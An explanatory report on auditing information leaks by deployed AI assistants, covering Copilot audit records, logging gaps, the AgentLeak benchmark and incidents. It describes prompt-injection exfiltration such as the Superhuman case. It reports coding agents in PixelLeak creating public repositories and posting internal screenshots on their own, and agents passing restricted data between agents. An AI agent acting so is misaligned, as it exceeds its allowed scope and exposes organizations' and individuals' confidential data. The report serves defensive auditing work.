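# Forensic auditing of information disclosure by deployed AI assistants

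## What counts as a leak by an AI assistant, and why is it hard to see afterwards?

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers people's questions and, in many workplaces, also reads their files, searches company records and sends messages for them. Forensic auditing means establishing afterwards whether the assistant gave information to someone who should not have had it. Auditors work from whatever the organization kept: transcripts (the saved text of prompts and answers), audit logs (the system's record of who used the assistant, when, and which resources it opened) and sometimes markers planted in documents beforehand. The work resembles a data breach investigation, but there may have been no break-in, because the assistant may have leaked the information simply by doing what a user asked.

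### How an assistant produces an answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, is a useful example because Microsoft has published an outline of how it works. Before the model receives a user's prompt, the software searches the user's emails, chats and documents for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input. This step is called retrieval, or "grounding" in Microsoft's terms. The model then writes a response from the enlarged prompt, and the app displays it. According to Microsoft, retrieval reaches only what the signed-in user already has permission to open.

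The model's input usually includes more than the question and the retrieved files. Developers add hidden instructions, called the system message. Microsoft gives the example of a line forbidding content that could cause physical, emotional or financial harm. Users attach files, images and links. Many assistants also call tools. The model might run a search, read the result, search again, and then send an email or change a calendar. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an assistant works this way, nobody can list in advance which documents it will access.

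Restricted content, meaning information that policy bars from a given recipient or use, can enter an assistant when a user pastes it in, retrieval fetches it, a tool returns it, or the model memorizes it in training. The assistant can then leak it, most obviously in the visible answer, but also in the description of a calendar event or a query to an outside search engine. In systems where several models divide the work, it can also leak through the messages they exchange. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark run on models from 2024, measured a leak rate of 68.8% in those internal messages and 27.2% in final outputs. It reports that checking only final outputs would miss 41.7% of violations. However, 41.7 is the total exposure of 68.9% minus the final-output rate, in percentage points, so if both rates count runs, the share of leaking runs missed is closer to 60%.

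### Content, recipient and rule

A disclosure, or leak, occurs when restricted content reaches a recipient or place that a rule barred it from. The content may be quoted, paraphrased or only implied. Nobody can identify a leak from the wording alone. In a pilot test reported in *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), an assistant scheduling a termination meeting revealed a covert investigation to the employee who was about to be fired. The same sentence would have been routine in a note to the HR manager running the case.

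Researchers usually take their idea of a leak from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it is shared. Staab and colleagues simplify this test so that a program can apply it. Each sensitive fact *f* has an allow-set *A(f)*, the people authorized to know it, and a leak is any action that conveys *f* to a recipient outside *A(f)*.

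The allow-set has to come from a source other than the document itself. Thornton and colleagues built an artificial clinic with 24 people and 105 documents, which makes 2,520 pairings of requester and document. Their policy permits 259 of them. In 367 of the refused pairings, the requester had the right job (a doctor, say) but no assigned relationship with that patient. Language models asked to label the documents assigned the right sensitivity tier to 78–86% of them but reproduced the list of permitted roles on as few as 23%. An auditor who has only the transcript has much the same problem. The text may look sensitive, but whether the reader was entitled to it depends on the version of the policy in force that day.

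Some leaks are easier to recognize than others, even when the policy is known. Staab and colleagues found that an assistant may transmit the protected fact, or more detail than the task needs. It may also send a suitable message through an unsuitable channel, such as a group thread, or leave the fact out but include enough context for a reader with some background knowledge to infer it. They consider this last kind particularly hard for filters to catch afterwards, because the protected fact may appear nowhere in the text.

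Restricted content also comes in two kinds. Confidential content, such as salaries, medical records, draft contracts and passwords, belongs to somebody. Dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon, is restricted because of what a reader could do with it. That restriction applies to nearly every user, so it matters much less who receives the content. Dangerous content may also have no source record (a stored document, message or tool result that the assistant took it from), because the model can produce it from training. Most published evidence on auditing concerns confidential content.

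### Four ways it happens

Over-broad permissions are the least dramatic cause. Suppose someone shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company and forgot about it, and nobody found it for years. Then an employee asks the assistant what people in her grade earn, and the assistant retrieves the spreadsheet and quotes it. Every component worked as designed. Thornton and colleagues call the general pattern scope mismatch, in which a person acting in good faith on legitimate work reaches data outside their role.

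In other cases the organization set a rule, but the control meant to enforce it failed. Sometimes the control is software with a bug. Often it is only the model's own judgment about what to pass on, and models have done poorly in tests of that judgment. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models simulated office tasks in which the available material mixed facts the recipient needed with facts the recipient should not see. The share of cases with at least one improper disclosure ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1's rate was low partly because it shared little, passing on only 53% of the necessary facts. The tasks involved no attacker, yet GPT-5's leakage rose substantially when users told it to be thorough, and its violation rate nearly doubled when they listed places to look.

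Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but later tests of six models by Staab and colleagues are not much more reassuring. Without added defenses, the assistants had no detected leak in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual steps, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences of about six tasks.

A user may also deliberately try to extract information they should not have. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a prompt to list all the salaries in a file, written to get the full contents from an assistant that should only summarize them. The prompt is some evidence that the user is an adversary, but a payroll clerk could type the same words for legitimate work.

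In prompt injection, a third party places text in a web page, email or document that the assistant reads and the model treats as an instruction. Microsoft (2025) warns that this can lead to theft of the user's data or actions taken with the user's credentials. In one scenario from Microsoft's 2026 guidance, a finance analyst asks for a summary of a news article. The link carries hidden instructions after the # sign, and the summarizing tool copies the whole link into the prompt, so the summary comes out slanted even though the analyst did nothing unsafe. No data leaves in that example, but theft was possible through SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that the security firm Varonis discovered and Microsoft has since patched. According to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), attackers could use crafted links to take emails and authentication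 codes.

The distinction matters to an investigator because the four cases call for different remedies and interviews with different people, even though the answer on the screen may look the same in each.

### Why the traces look ordinary

An outsider who breaks into a network and steals files tends to leave recognizable signs, such as logins from unfamiliar addresses or at odd hours, malicious programs on a machine, or a bulk transfer to an unknown server. Security teams have spent decades building alarms for these signs, but a conversational leak may set off none of them. For example, an authorized user might sign in from her usual laptop, make a reasonable request and get a few paragraphs in reply. If the assistant paraphrased, a search for the original wording will not find the leak.

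An organization also can't count on users' complaints to reveal leaks. In their pilot, Staab and colleagues ran an assistant built on OpenClaw, a software agent that acts on a user's behalf, through 240 steps and found 87 privacy failures. In 67 of them, the assistant also completed the task, so the user had little reason to look closer.

Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026) describes the modern workplace as more heavily documented than ever, and assistants add records of their own. But these records show no obvious sign of wrongdoing. Microsoft's introduction to a playbook for investigators (2026) describes the task as deciding whether recorded activity reflects normal use, a policy violation or a compromise, and calls for the same rigor that response teams already apply to devices, identities and cloud infrastructure. For a conversational leak,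 the difficult distinction is between normal use and a policy violation, because the same event can look like either depending on which rule the investigator applies.

### The Copilot Chat fault of early 2026

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, shows how much interpretations of what counts as a leak can differ. Organizations can give an email a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" and write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot can use an item only if the user has the right to see it, and the rule can exclude the item's content from Copilot's answers even then. An employee can therefore be allowed to open a labelled email that Copilot is not allowed to summarize for her.

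Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the rule working rather than the fault, because Microsoft's repair had reached the author's system by the time of the test. The author sent a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Even this correct refusal confirms that such a message exists.

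By the same account, customers first reported on 21 January 2026 that the rule was failing. A code error let Copilot pick up and summarize labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected. Microsoft issued a service alert on 3 February. The Stack, which saw the log of alerts, reports that engineers identified a code issue and began deploying a patch within three hours of first logging the problem. The alert was blandly worded, describing Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", and it went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later. By then Microsoft had dated the issue back to 21 January, though The Stack could not establish whether the rule broke that day or somebody first complained that day.

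Deploying the fix took longer than writing it. Microsoft was contacting a subset of affected users on 18 February, and by 20 February, according to TechInformed, the fix had reached most affected environments. TechInformed also found that the public copies of the incident notice did not include the date the defect arose, the number of organizations affected or the number of emails processed.

Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see." It said that the user had written the emails, that access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", and that Copilot had only departed from its intended design, which excludes protected content. Office 365 IT Pros concedes that drafts matter less because they are personal to their author, but says "a policy is a policy" and Copilot should not violate it. Underhill (2026),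 in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, accepts that users saw only what they could already open but still classes the event as a failure of policy enforcement. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls it unauthorized access to private emails and a violation of privacy rights.

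Much of the disagreement depends on which rule is at issue. If the rule concerns who may read an email, Microsoft's account is plausible, because Copilot searches with the permissions of the person asking, and no published evidence shows a summary reaching anyone else. The OECD entry goes further than that evidence. TechRadar noted that sent threads presumably include other people's incoming messages, which would make "written by the user" too narrow a description, but the user could read those too. If the rule concerns what Copilot may process, however, the content went where the organization had barred it from going. Under the definition above, that counts as a disclosure to a place rather than to a new person, and the policies do not seem to have "remained intact" in any sense that would matter to the organizations that set them. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether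 sensitive information had crossed trust boundaries inside organizations.

An auditor would have found little evidence of a leak in the transcripts, which would have shown employees asking about their own correspondence and receiving accurate summaries. The label on the source record indicated the leak.

### Measuring a detector

Because individual leaks look ordinary, auditors often run a detector over thousands of saved answers and read the ones it flags. Three numbers describe how well the detector works. Recall is the share of real leaks it flags, precision is the share of its flags that are real leaks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers it flags.

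Take 1,000 saved answers, of which 10 are leaks, and a detector with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real leaks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless answers | 40 | 950 | 990 |

Recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 40 out of 990, or about 4%. Precision is only 8 out of 48, about 17%, so five of every six flagged answers are harmless, and somebody has to read every flagged answer. Precision is low because leaks are rare. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *p* of answers that are leaks, precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If 100 of the 1,000 answers were leaks, the same detector would reach a precision of about 69%.

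Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be high even when a detector is poor, for the same reason. Thornton and colleagues tested models on 214 information flows from court cases under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The best configuration decided 87.8% of them correctly but permitted 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures, so its recall as a detector of unlawful disclosures was 45%. They could compute that figure because the courts had already ruled on every case. An organization auditing its own assistant seldom knows how many leaks its detector missed, so it has to estimate recall by planting known examples or by having people read a sample of the answers that the detector passed.

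## What do an assistant's logs record?

An auditor can only examine what a system saved. For an ordinary database, a log entry listing the user, the record and the time is often enough to establish who saw what. An assistant's logs need to include more, because the assistant also retrieves material and may act through tools.

### The layers of a full record

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an assistant's work into eight stages, from the user's prompt through retrieval, planning and tool use to delivery of the answer, and argues for keeping records throughout. A full record has seven layers, arranged by what an investigator needs to find out.

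| Layer | What it holds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| User and session | Account, time, device, conversation identifier | Who asked, and when? |
| Prompt | The words typed, plus attached files and links | Did the user ask for restricted content? |
| System instructions and model version | Hidden instructions, model name, policy settings | Which rules was the assistant running under? |
| Retrieved passages | File identifiers and the text placed in the model's input | Which restricted content did the model have in front of it? |
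| Tool calls and results | Each tool's name, the arguments sent, the output returned | Did anything leave by a route other than the answer? |
| Answer | The text displayed, and any draft from before filtering | What did the user receive? |
| Later sharing | Forwarded messages, exports, published files | Who else received it? |

In the example of the forgotten salary spreadsheet, an auditor who has only the assistant's answer cannot tell whether the figures came from the spreadsheet or from something the employee pasted in herself. The retrieval record would show that the assistant opened the spreadsheet, but on its own it would not show whether any salary reached her.

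For data leakage, Zhang and colleagues want a log that links each user and query to the documents retrieved, so that someone can check each retrieval against the document's access list. They would also save the unfiltered draft, the filtered answer, and the result of any automatic scan for sensitive data. If the scan found sensitive data that the system did not redact, they would treat the event as a high-priority incident. Their position paper does not test whether these records would have exposed real leaks.

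Existing logging systems tend to omit the same items from this list. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of the records left by agents, which are assistants that act through tools over many steps. These records commonly include inputs, outputs and timings, but less consistently include messages between agents and information about permissions. Missing permission information complicates a leak investigation because a log can show that an agent opened a file without showing what entitled it to do so.

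What the logs record also depends on where the logging software sits. Most of the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed log from inside the agent's program, which captures context such as the task and the step. A smaller group intercepts traffic at the program's boundary, for instance at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and few systems do both. Interception can catch activity that the program's own logging misses, but somebody then has to match each outgoing request to the agent and task behind it.

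A complete log also creates a new hazard because it puts restricted content in one more place. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logging software writes the customer's card number and security code to a file in plain text, where anyone who can open the log can read them. Storing the record of events separately from the text, as Microsoft does, can limit the damage.

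### One Copilot audit record, field by field

If an organization has auditing enabled, Microsoft logs Copilot interactions automatically, with no further setup. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a complete sample record, in which an administrator used Copilot's chat through Bing. These are its main fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
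| UserId, CreationTime | An administrator's account; 14 December 2023, 02:11 | Who used Copilot, and when |
| ClientIP, ClientRegion | An internet address; "IN" | Roughly where the request came from |
| AppHost | Bing | Which application hosted the chat |
| AISystemPlugin | BingWebSearch | Copilot used the public web as well as company files |
| AccessedResources | Document1.docx, with its location, a label identifier and the action "Read" | Which files Copilot used, and how sensitive they were |
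| Messages | Two identifiers, one marked as the prompt | One question and one answer exist |
| ModelTransparencyDetails | DEEP_LEO | Which model replied |
| ThreadId | A long identifier | Which conversation the exchange belongs to |

AccessedResources is the most useful field for a leak investigation. It shows an item's sensitivity label as a string of letters and digits, which the auditor has to match to a name such as "Confidential". According to Microsoft, the field can also include the policy that blocked or restricted access to an item, and whether Copilot's action on it succeeded. In the Copilot Chat fault of early 2026, an auditor would have looked for successful reads of labelled emails that a policy should have blocked.

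The field identifies only whole files and messages, not the passages Copilot used. If it lists a 60-page contract, the answer may have quoted the contract's confidential pricing schedule or only its title.

AccessedResources can also be empty when a document was involved. In a second sample record, the same administrator used Copilot inside Word with AboutElephants.docx open. The file appears under Contexts, which describes where the user was working, but AccessedResources is empty. An auditor who searched only AccessedResources for that file would miss the interaction. Faults can also leave gaps. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a fault, since repaired, that affected files stored in SharePoint.

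Newer records have two warning flags. XPIADetected applies to a particular resource and indicates that Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in it (XPIA stands for "cross prompt injection attack"). JailbreakDetected applies to a prompt and indicates that the user seemed to be trying to get around the model's restrictions. Automatic detectors set both flags, so a value of "false" means only that the detector found nothing. Neither flag is in the schema published with the 2023 samples, so their absence from old records is not evidence of whether an attack occurred.

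The Messages field contains message identifiers but not the text of the messages. Microsoft's pages are not quite consistent on this point. One post, about feeding these records into security tools, says they include "prompt content". But the published list of fields has no field for the text, and *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, states that audit logs do not include the text of prompts or responses. An investigator will probably need to look for the text elsewhere.

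### Where the text is kept

Microsoft stores the text of each Copilot prompt and each answer in the user's mailbox, as separate items in a hidden folder that neither the user nor an administrator can open directly. Investigators retrieve them with eDiscovery, a search tool in Microsoft's Purview compliance suite that lawyers also use to collect emails for court cases.

To run the search, the investigator adds the user's mailbox as a source and filters for "Copilot activity", which selects the item types that Copilot creates. The investigator can then narrow the results by date and keyword, but a keyword search returns only the individual messages that contain the keyword. If an employee asked about "Project Bunny" and Copilot's answer never used that name, a search for it would return the question without the answer. davidrobbins describes an option that adds the rest of the conversation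 from 12 hours before and after each match. Another option collects the files that an answer links to, but makes the export much larger.

The conversation on a user's screen doesn't reliably show what is still stored. In an example from Microsoft, an organization keeps Copilot messages for 30 days and then deletes them. If a user deletes a prompt after 10 days, the stored copy moves to a second hidden folder, where investigators can still find it until the 30 days are up and a cleanup job has run. Even a policy that deletes messages after one day can take as long as 16 days to remove them permanently. A legal hold on the mailbox suspends permanent deletion, so placing one is a sensible early step.

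Cleaning up after a leak can destroy the evidence of it, because the saved answer contains the restricted text. Microsoft offers a way to delete such items after a spill, up to ten per mailbox at a time, once an administrator has lifted any hold or retention policy on the mailbox. An administrator who deletes the answer before exporting a copy may lose the only record of what the assistant disclosed.

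### Defaults at other companies

An organization that uses several AI products may have good records for one and almost none for another. Microsoft Purview can collect conversations from other companies' products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, Google Gemini and DeepSeek. According to Microsoft, Purview's retention policies cover prompts and answers from these products only if the customer has set up a collection policy that captures content. To get audit records for non-Microsoft applications, the customer must also turn on a separately billed feature. Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days.

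Companies that build their own assistants on a cloud provider's models usually also have to decide whether to log conversations. As of 2025, Amazon Bedrock left invocation logging off by default. Once a customer turned it on, Bedrock sent the full text of requests and responses to the customer's own storage, and the customer decided how long to keep it. Amazon's general activity log, CloudTrail, recorded calls to the models even when invocation logging was off, but it did not include the conversation. Google Cloud's Vertex AI also required customers to turn on the logging of requests and responses, which it saved to a database table the customer controlled. Audit logs showing who had called the model were a separate optional setting and were kept for 30 days by default.

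The workplace versions of ChatGPT and Claude store conversations so that users can see their history. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a compliance interface through which a customer's software can retrieve the conversation text. The customer has to arrange access and connect software to the interface, and how far back the text goes depends largely on the retention period the customer has chosen. Vendors often revise these settings, so an investigator needs to know what the configuration was on the day of the suspected leak.

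### What a chat transcript leaves out

Even a perfect copy of the prompts and answers can miss a disclosure, because Copilot also saves material in several places outside the conversation. Copilot Pages, documents that the assistant drafts and the user edits, sit in SharePoint, so mailbox searches and holds do not cover them. When the Facilitator assistant takes notes in a Teams meeting, the notes go to the OneDrive of whoever started it, while any task it assigns goes to the assignee's mailbox.

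Memory is easier to overlook. Copilot can save facts about a user for later conversations, and Microsoft stores them as hidden entries among the user's contacts. davidrobbins warns that retention policies and legal holds do not cover these entries, and that deleting a conversation does not delete memories derived from it. A restricted fact could therefore remain in memory after the transcript in which it first appeared is gone. A user could also delete the memory that would have explained a later answer.

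Tool calls can send information out of the organization even when the visible answer looks harmless. If an assistant researching a customer's company includes details of an unannounced merger in a web search query, the search provider receives those details, but the user may see only a summary of the results.

An assistant can also disclose information through a link, without any obvious tool call. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on the email assistant Superhuman. A user asked for a summary of recent mail, and a prompt injection in one of the emails got the assistant to send content from dozens of others to the attacker's Google Form. The app allowed images to load from Google's documents site, where a Google Form can store data that arrives in an image's address. A log that kept only the words on the screen could omit that address and the stolen text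 it contained.

### AgentLeak: leaks between agents

*AgentLeak*, a benchmark from February 2026, is the most detailed measurement of how much an audit misses by reading only final answers. It has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, legal and corporate work. Each scenario has a "vault" of typically 29 sensitive facts, about three of which the task requires. Two professionals from the relevant field decided which facts were necessary. Any other fact in the vault counts as a leak if it appears in a channel where the scenario does not allow it.

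The researchers ran the scenarios on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. That gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. They defined seven channels and measured three of them at full scale:

| Channel | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Arguments sent to tools | 62–86%, depending on the model (100 scenarios each) |
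| System logs | Higher than for tool arguments (same sample) |
| Results returned by tools | Demonstration only |
| Saved files | Demonstration only |

In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. In *AgentLeak*, 2,076 of the 4,979 two-agent runs (41.7%) had a clean final answer but leaked through an internal channel. An audit of final answers would have missed these runs, which made up about 60% of all the runs that leaked.

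The share of leaking runs that an output audit would have missed varied widely by model. It was about 88% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 45% for GPT-4o-mini, which leaked far more often in its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest leak rate in its answers, at 3.3%, but its messages between agents leaked in 28.1% of runs. A low leak rate in a model's answers is therefore weak evidence about what it discloses to other agents.

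Output filters widen this gap. In a smaller test without attackers, filtering final answers reduced their leak rate from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%. The filter protects the user-facing channel, but it also removes the evidence that an auditor reading transcripts would have found.

To find the leaks, the researchers used a detector with three tiers. A text search looks for canary tokens, the unique strings planted in the vault for this purpose. Pattern matching then picks out items with a recognizable format, such as US social security numbers and payment card numbers. Finally, an AI judge, by default a small model called Qwen-2.5-7B, looks for vault facts in other words, such as a remark that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" in place of the diagnostic code. On 1,000 labelled test segments the results were:

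| Method | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary search | 8.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Canary search and patterns | 18.0% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| AI judge alone | 92.6% | 94.1% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 95.2% | 4.8% |

Most of the detected leaks were paraphrases, which explains why the judge accounts for nearly all the detections. Some of the figures call for caution. The last two rows suggest that adding more ways to flag a segment lowered the false-positive rate, which should not happen, and elsewhere the paper gives a rate of 4.8% for the judge alone. The precision figures also imply that about half the test segments contained a leak. If only 1% did, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 16%. A human expert checked 100 of the detected leaks and agreed with 94, which supports the headline rates but does not show how many leaks the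 detector missed.

A more basic objection is that many of these leaks may have harmed nobody. Both agents belong to the same system, and *AgentLeak* explicitly measures sharing beyond what the task needs, not information reaching an outsider. Whether such sharing counts as a disclosure depends on whether a rule bars the second agent, or the place where its messages are stored, from having the data. It might count at a hospital that must limit even internal use of patient records, but probably not at a company whose two agents run under one employee's account and save nothing.

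The test also used models from 2024 and only two agents at a time, so its percentages are a poor guide to any system in use today. But whatever the exact rates, an auditor cannot find a leak in messages that nobody saved. Leaks also happen without an attacker. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of the runs with no attack and in 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks.

### PixelLeak: screenshots in public view

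In September 2026 the security company Glow reported a large disclosure that happened almost entirely outside the chat. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes more than 13,000 internal images that AI coding agents posted publicly on GitHub, where many companies store their software. The agents were working for developers at over 300 organizations. Glow made the count itself, and it sells security products. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, gives the same main figures.

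The developers had asked agents to attach before-and-after screenshots when they changed the look of a program, so that colleagues could review the work. GitHub lets a person attach images through a web browser, but the agents worked through typed commands and could not use that feature. Many of them instead put the images in a public repository (a project folder that anyone can open) and linked to them from the private review.

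Glow reproduced the behavior with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model on a private Minesweeper game. The agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that images in the private repository would appear broken to reviewers, so it had created a new public repository to hold them. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the reviewers were able to see the images.

The consequences at real companies were more serious. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to an internal billing screen published a utility company's billing records, which were still online when Glow reported the exposure. At a software vendor, over a dozen agents made public posting a standard step within a week. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

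Ordinary checks missed the images for several reasons. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub account. About a third of the affected organizations had developers running gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews, and some agents found and used it on their own. Leak scanners helped little because they generally read text, not images.

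A similar thing happened with written material on ClawdINT, a website where AI agents publish assessments of current events. Olejnik reports in *When your AI agent publishes internal data* that an agent posted a well-structured analysis there and correctly marked its source, a cybersecurity firm's internal platform to which the agent apparently had access.

In cases like these, the tool-call layer is the most likely to contain direct evidence, because the agent has to issue commands to create a public repository and upload a file to it. But the billing-screen agent ran on an employee's laptop, so a record of its commands would help only if the company had collected it. Without that record, the company has to start by searching public repositories. Glow advises companies to list all current and former contributors to their private code and search those people's personal accounts. The search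 should also cover files attached to software releases, because images can remain available there even when the repository looks empty.

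## Can the logs be trusted to be complete and unaltered?

A log can mislead an investigator if it is incomplete, meaning that some events were never recorded, or if it lacks integrity, meaning that somebody altered or removed entries afterwards. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that auditing standards for company accounts draw a similar distinction between showing that the recorded events happened and showing that every event was recorded. Most of the engineering on agent logs concerns integrity, but two documented failures in Microsoft's Copilot products were failures of completeness.

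### Files that Copilot used but did not log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was generating audit log entries to test one of Pistachio's own features when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without the file being named in the log, contrary to Microsoft's documentation. He then found that a user could cause this gap deliberately with a small change to the request, even for files the user had never opened through Copilot. His account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, includes screenshots of the deliberate gap but not the accidental one, because Copilot had since cut off the relevant chat. The evidence that the gap could occur by accident is therefore his own recollection.

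Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman called the log "empty". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, which relies on his post alone, describes file access with no log entry. But Office 365 IT Pros describes an audit event that existed but did not name the file. An investigator needs those events to list the interactions from that period that name no file, and can then read the saved prompts and answers if the organization still has them.

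Korman reported the flaw immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behavior had changed, although Microsoft still stated on its status page that it was trying to reproduce the flaw. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August. Microsoft had rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical".

Microsoft decided not to issue a CVE, the public catalogue number that security teams use to track a flaw. It first said that it issues CVEs when customers have to act to protect themselves, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman replied that Microsoft's published policy said otherwise. Microsoft then said that the flaw was not critical. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft had promised about a year earlier to issue CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services even when customers don't have to do anything.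 Korman accepts that the second reason fits the policy but disagrees with the policy. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it did not plan to notify customers either, and he reports no separate reason for that decision.

A repair does not restore missing audit entries, so the argument that customers had nothing to do is less reasonable here than for a flaw whose harm ends with the repair. A hospital that relied on its logs to show who had read a patient's file would have needed to know that the entries from before 18 August 2025 might be incomplete. Microsoft did tell affected customers about an earlier loss, Cybersecurity Dive reports, after a bug in its internal monitoring software in September 2024 destroyed part of more than two weeks of security logs, including some from Purview.

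The Copilot gap was probably at least a year old when Korman found it. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had described it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, and Korman says Bargury had also disclosed it to Microsoft.

### Unlogged changes in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. A leak investigation may depend on the tool's administrative log, because a change of settings can expose an agent's data to new people or stop the agent from saving conversations. On 29 August 2025 the monitoring company Datadog found that the log omitted four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged: changes to how an agent checks a user's identity, changes to its conversation logging, sharing the agent with other users, and publishing a new version.

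Someone with editing rights could therefore have exposed an agent to outsiders and turned off recording of its conversations with them, and neither change would have been logged. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) presents this as a possibility and reports no actual case.

Microsoft rated this flaw "important" too, and by 5 October all four kinds of entry were appearing. By 13 November, the entries for identity checks and for conversation logging had stopped appearing again in Datadog's retests. An investigator would probably need these two most. Microsoft prepared another fix for mid-January 2026, after which one of the two appeared some of the time. On 2 March, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Both kinds of entry were still unreliable when Datadog published its findings on 10 March.

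### Who should write the entry

Microsoft designed the log to record a file-access event when a person opens a file in SharePoint, but only a Copilot interaction when Copilot opens the file for them. Korman thinks this is correct, since the user never opened the file directly. But it meant that when Copilot's record left out a file, there was no file-access event to show that Copilot had opened it.

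It would be safer for the component that serves the file, such as the file store or a search index, to write its own log entry naming both the assistant and the user. The document request it receives doesn't need to include the user's instructions for presenting the answer, so the wording of a prompt should not affect what it logs.

Few agent systems seem to keep a record that is independent of the harness, the software that runs the agent. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. AI models and a panel of people also read records that the researchers had altered, and the best reader noticed only half of the alterations. Zhao reports that, in the same project, the researchers left events out of a harness's log or added false ones 28 times. A tamper-evident chain over that log flagged none of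 these changes, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

A log can also miss an entry if the system crashes after releasing an answer but before saving the entry. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent may make a tool call. The service must save each decision before announcing it, and it returns an error if it cannot save the decision. Shaw crashed, froze, disconnected and overloaded parts of the system in 70 runs, with 155,946 requests, then compared the log with a separate record kept by the requesting program and found that the log contained every announced decision.

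For comparison, Shaw changed a database setting so that the service could send out decisions before they were safely on disk. Over five runs, crashes lost seven decisions that the requesting program had already received, but the log passed its integrity check every time.

Saving the decision to provide this guarantee took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. On a single laptop, one customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second before delays became long. The log also contained 287 decisions that the requesting program never received, so an entry showed that the service had allowed an action, not that the action took place. Similarly, a file store that logged each file before releasing it would have some entries for files that never arrived, but an investigator can deal with that error much more easily than with a missing entry.

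### Testing for missing entries

Datadog found the Copilot Studio gaps by creating an agent, making changes that the documentation listed as logged, waiting 24 hours for delayed entries, and searching the log for each change. Any customer can repeat this test. An organization can check file-access logging the same way by using a test account to ask the assistant about a harmless planted document and then looking for that document in the log.

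One successful test is weak evidence that a log is complete if faults are intermittent. If the software drops one entry in ten at random, a single test has a 90% chance of passing, and a 95% chance of catching the fault takes 29 tests. The tests also need variety, because faults are not always random. The fault in Korman's case depended on how the user phrased the request, so a script that repeated one standard question might have passed every time. Testing needs to continue after a fix, because two of Datadog's four entries failed again within weeks of the repair.

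Test events can reveal that a log has gaps but not how many real events it missed. If two logs cover the same activity, their overlap gives an estimate. Suppose the file store logged 80 accesses, the assistant's log has 60, and 48 appear in both. The assistant's log recorded 48 of the file store's 80, or 60%. If it recorded 60% of all accesses, its 60 entries imply a total of 100. The two logs together contain 92 different accesses, so about eight are in neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

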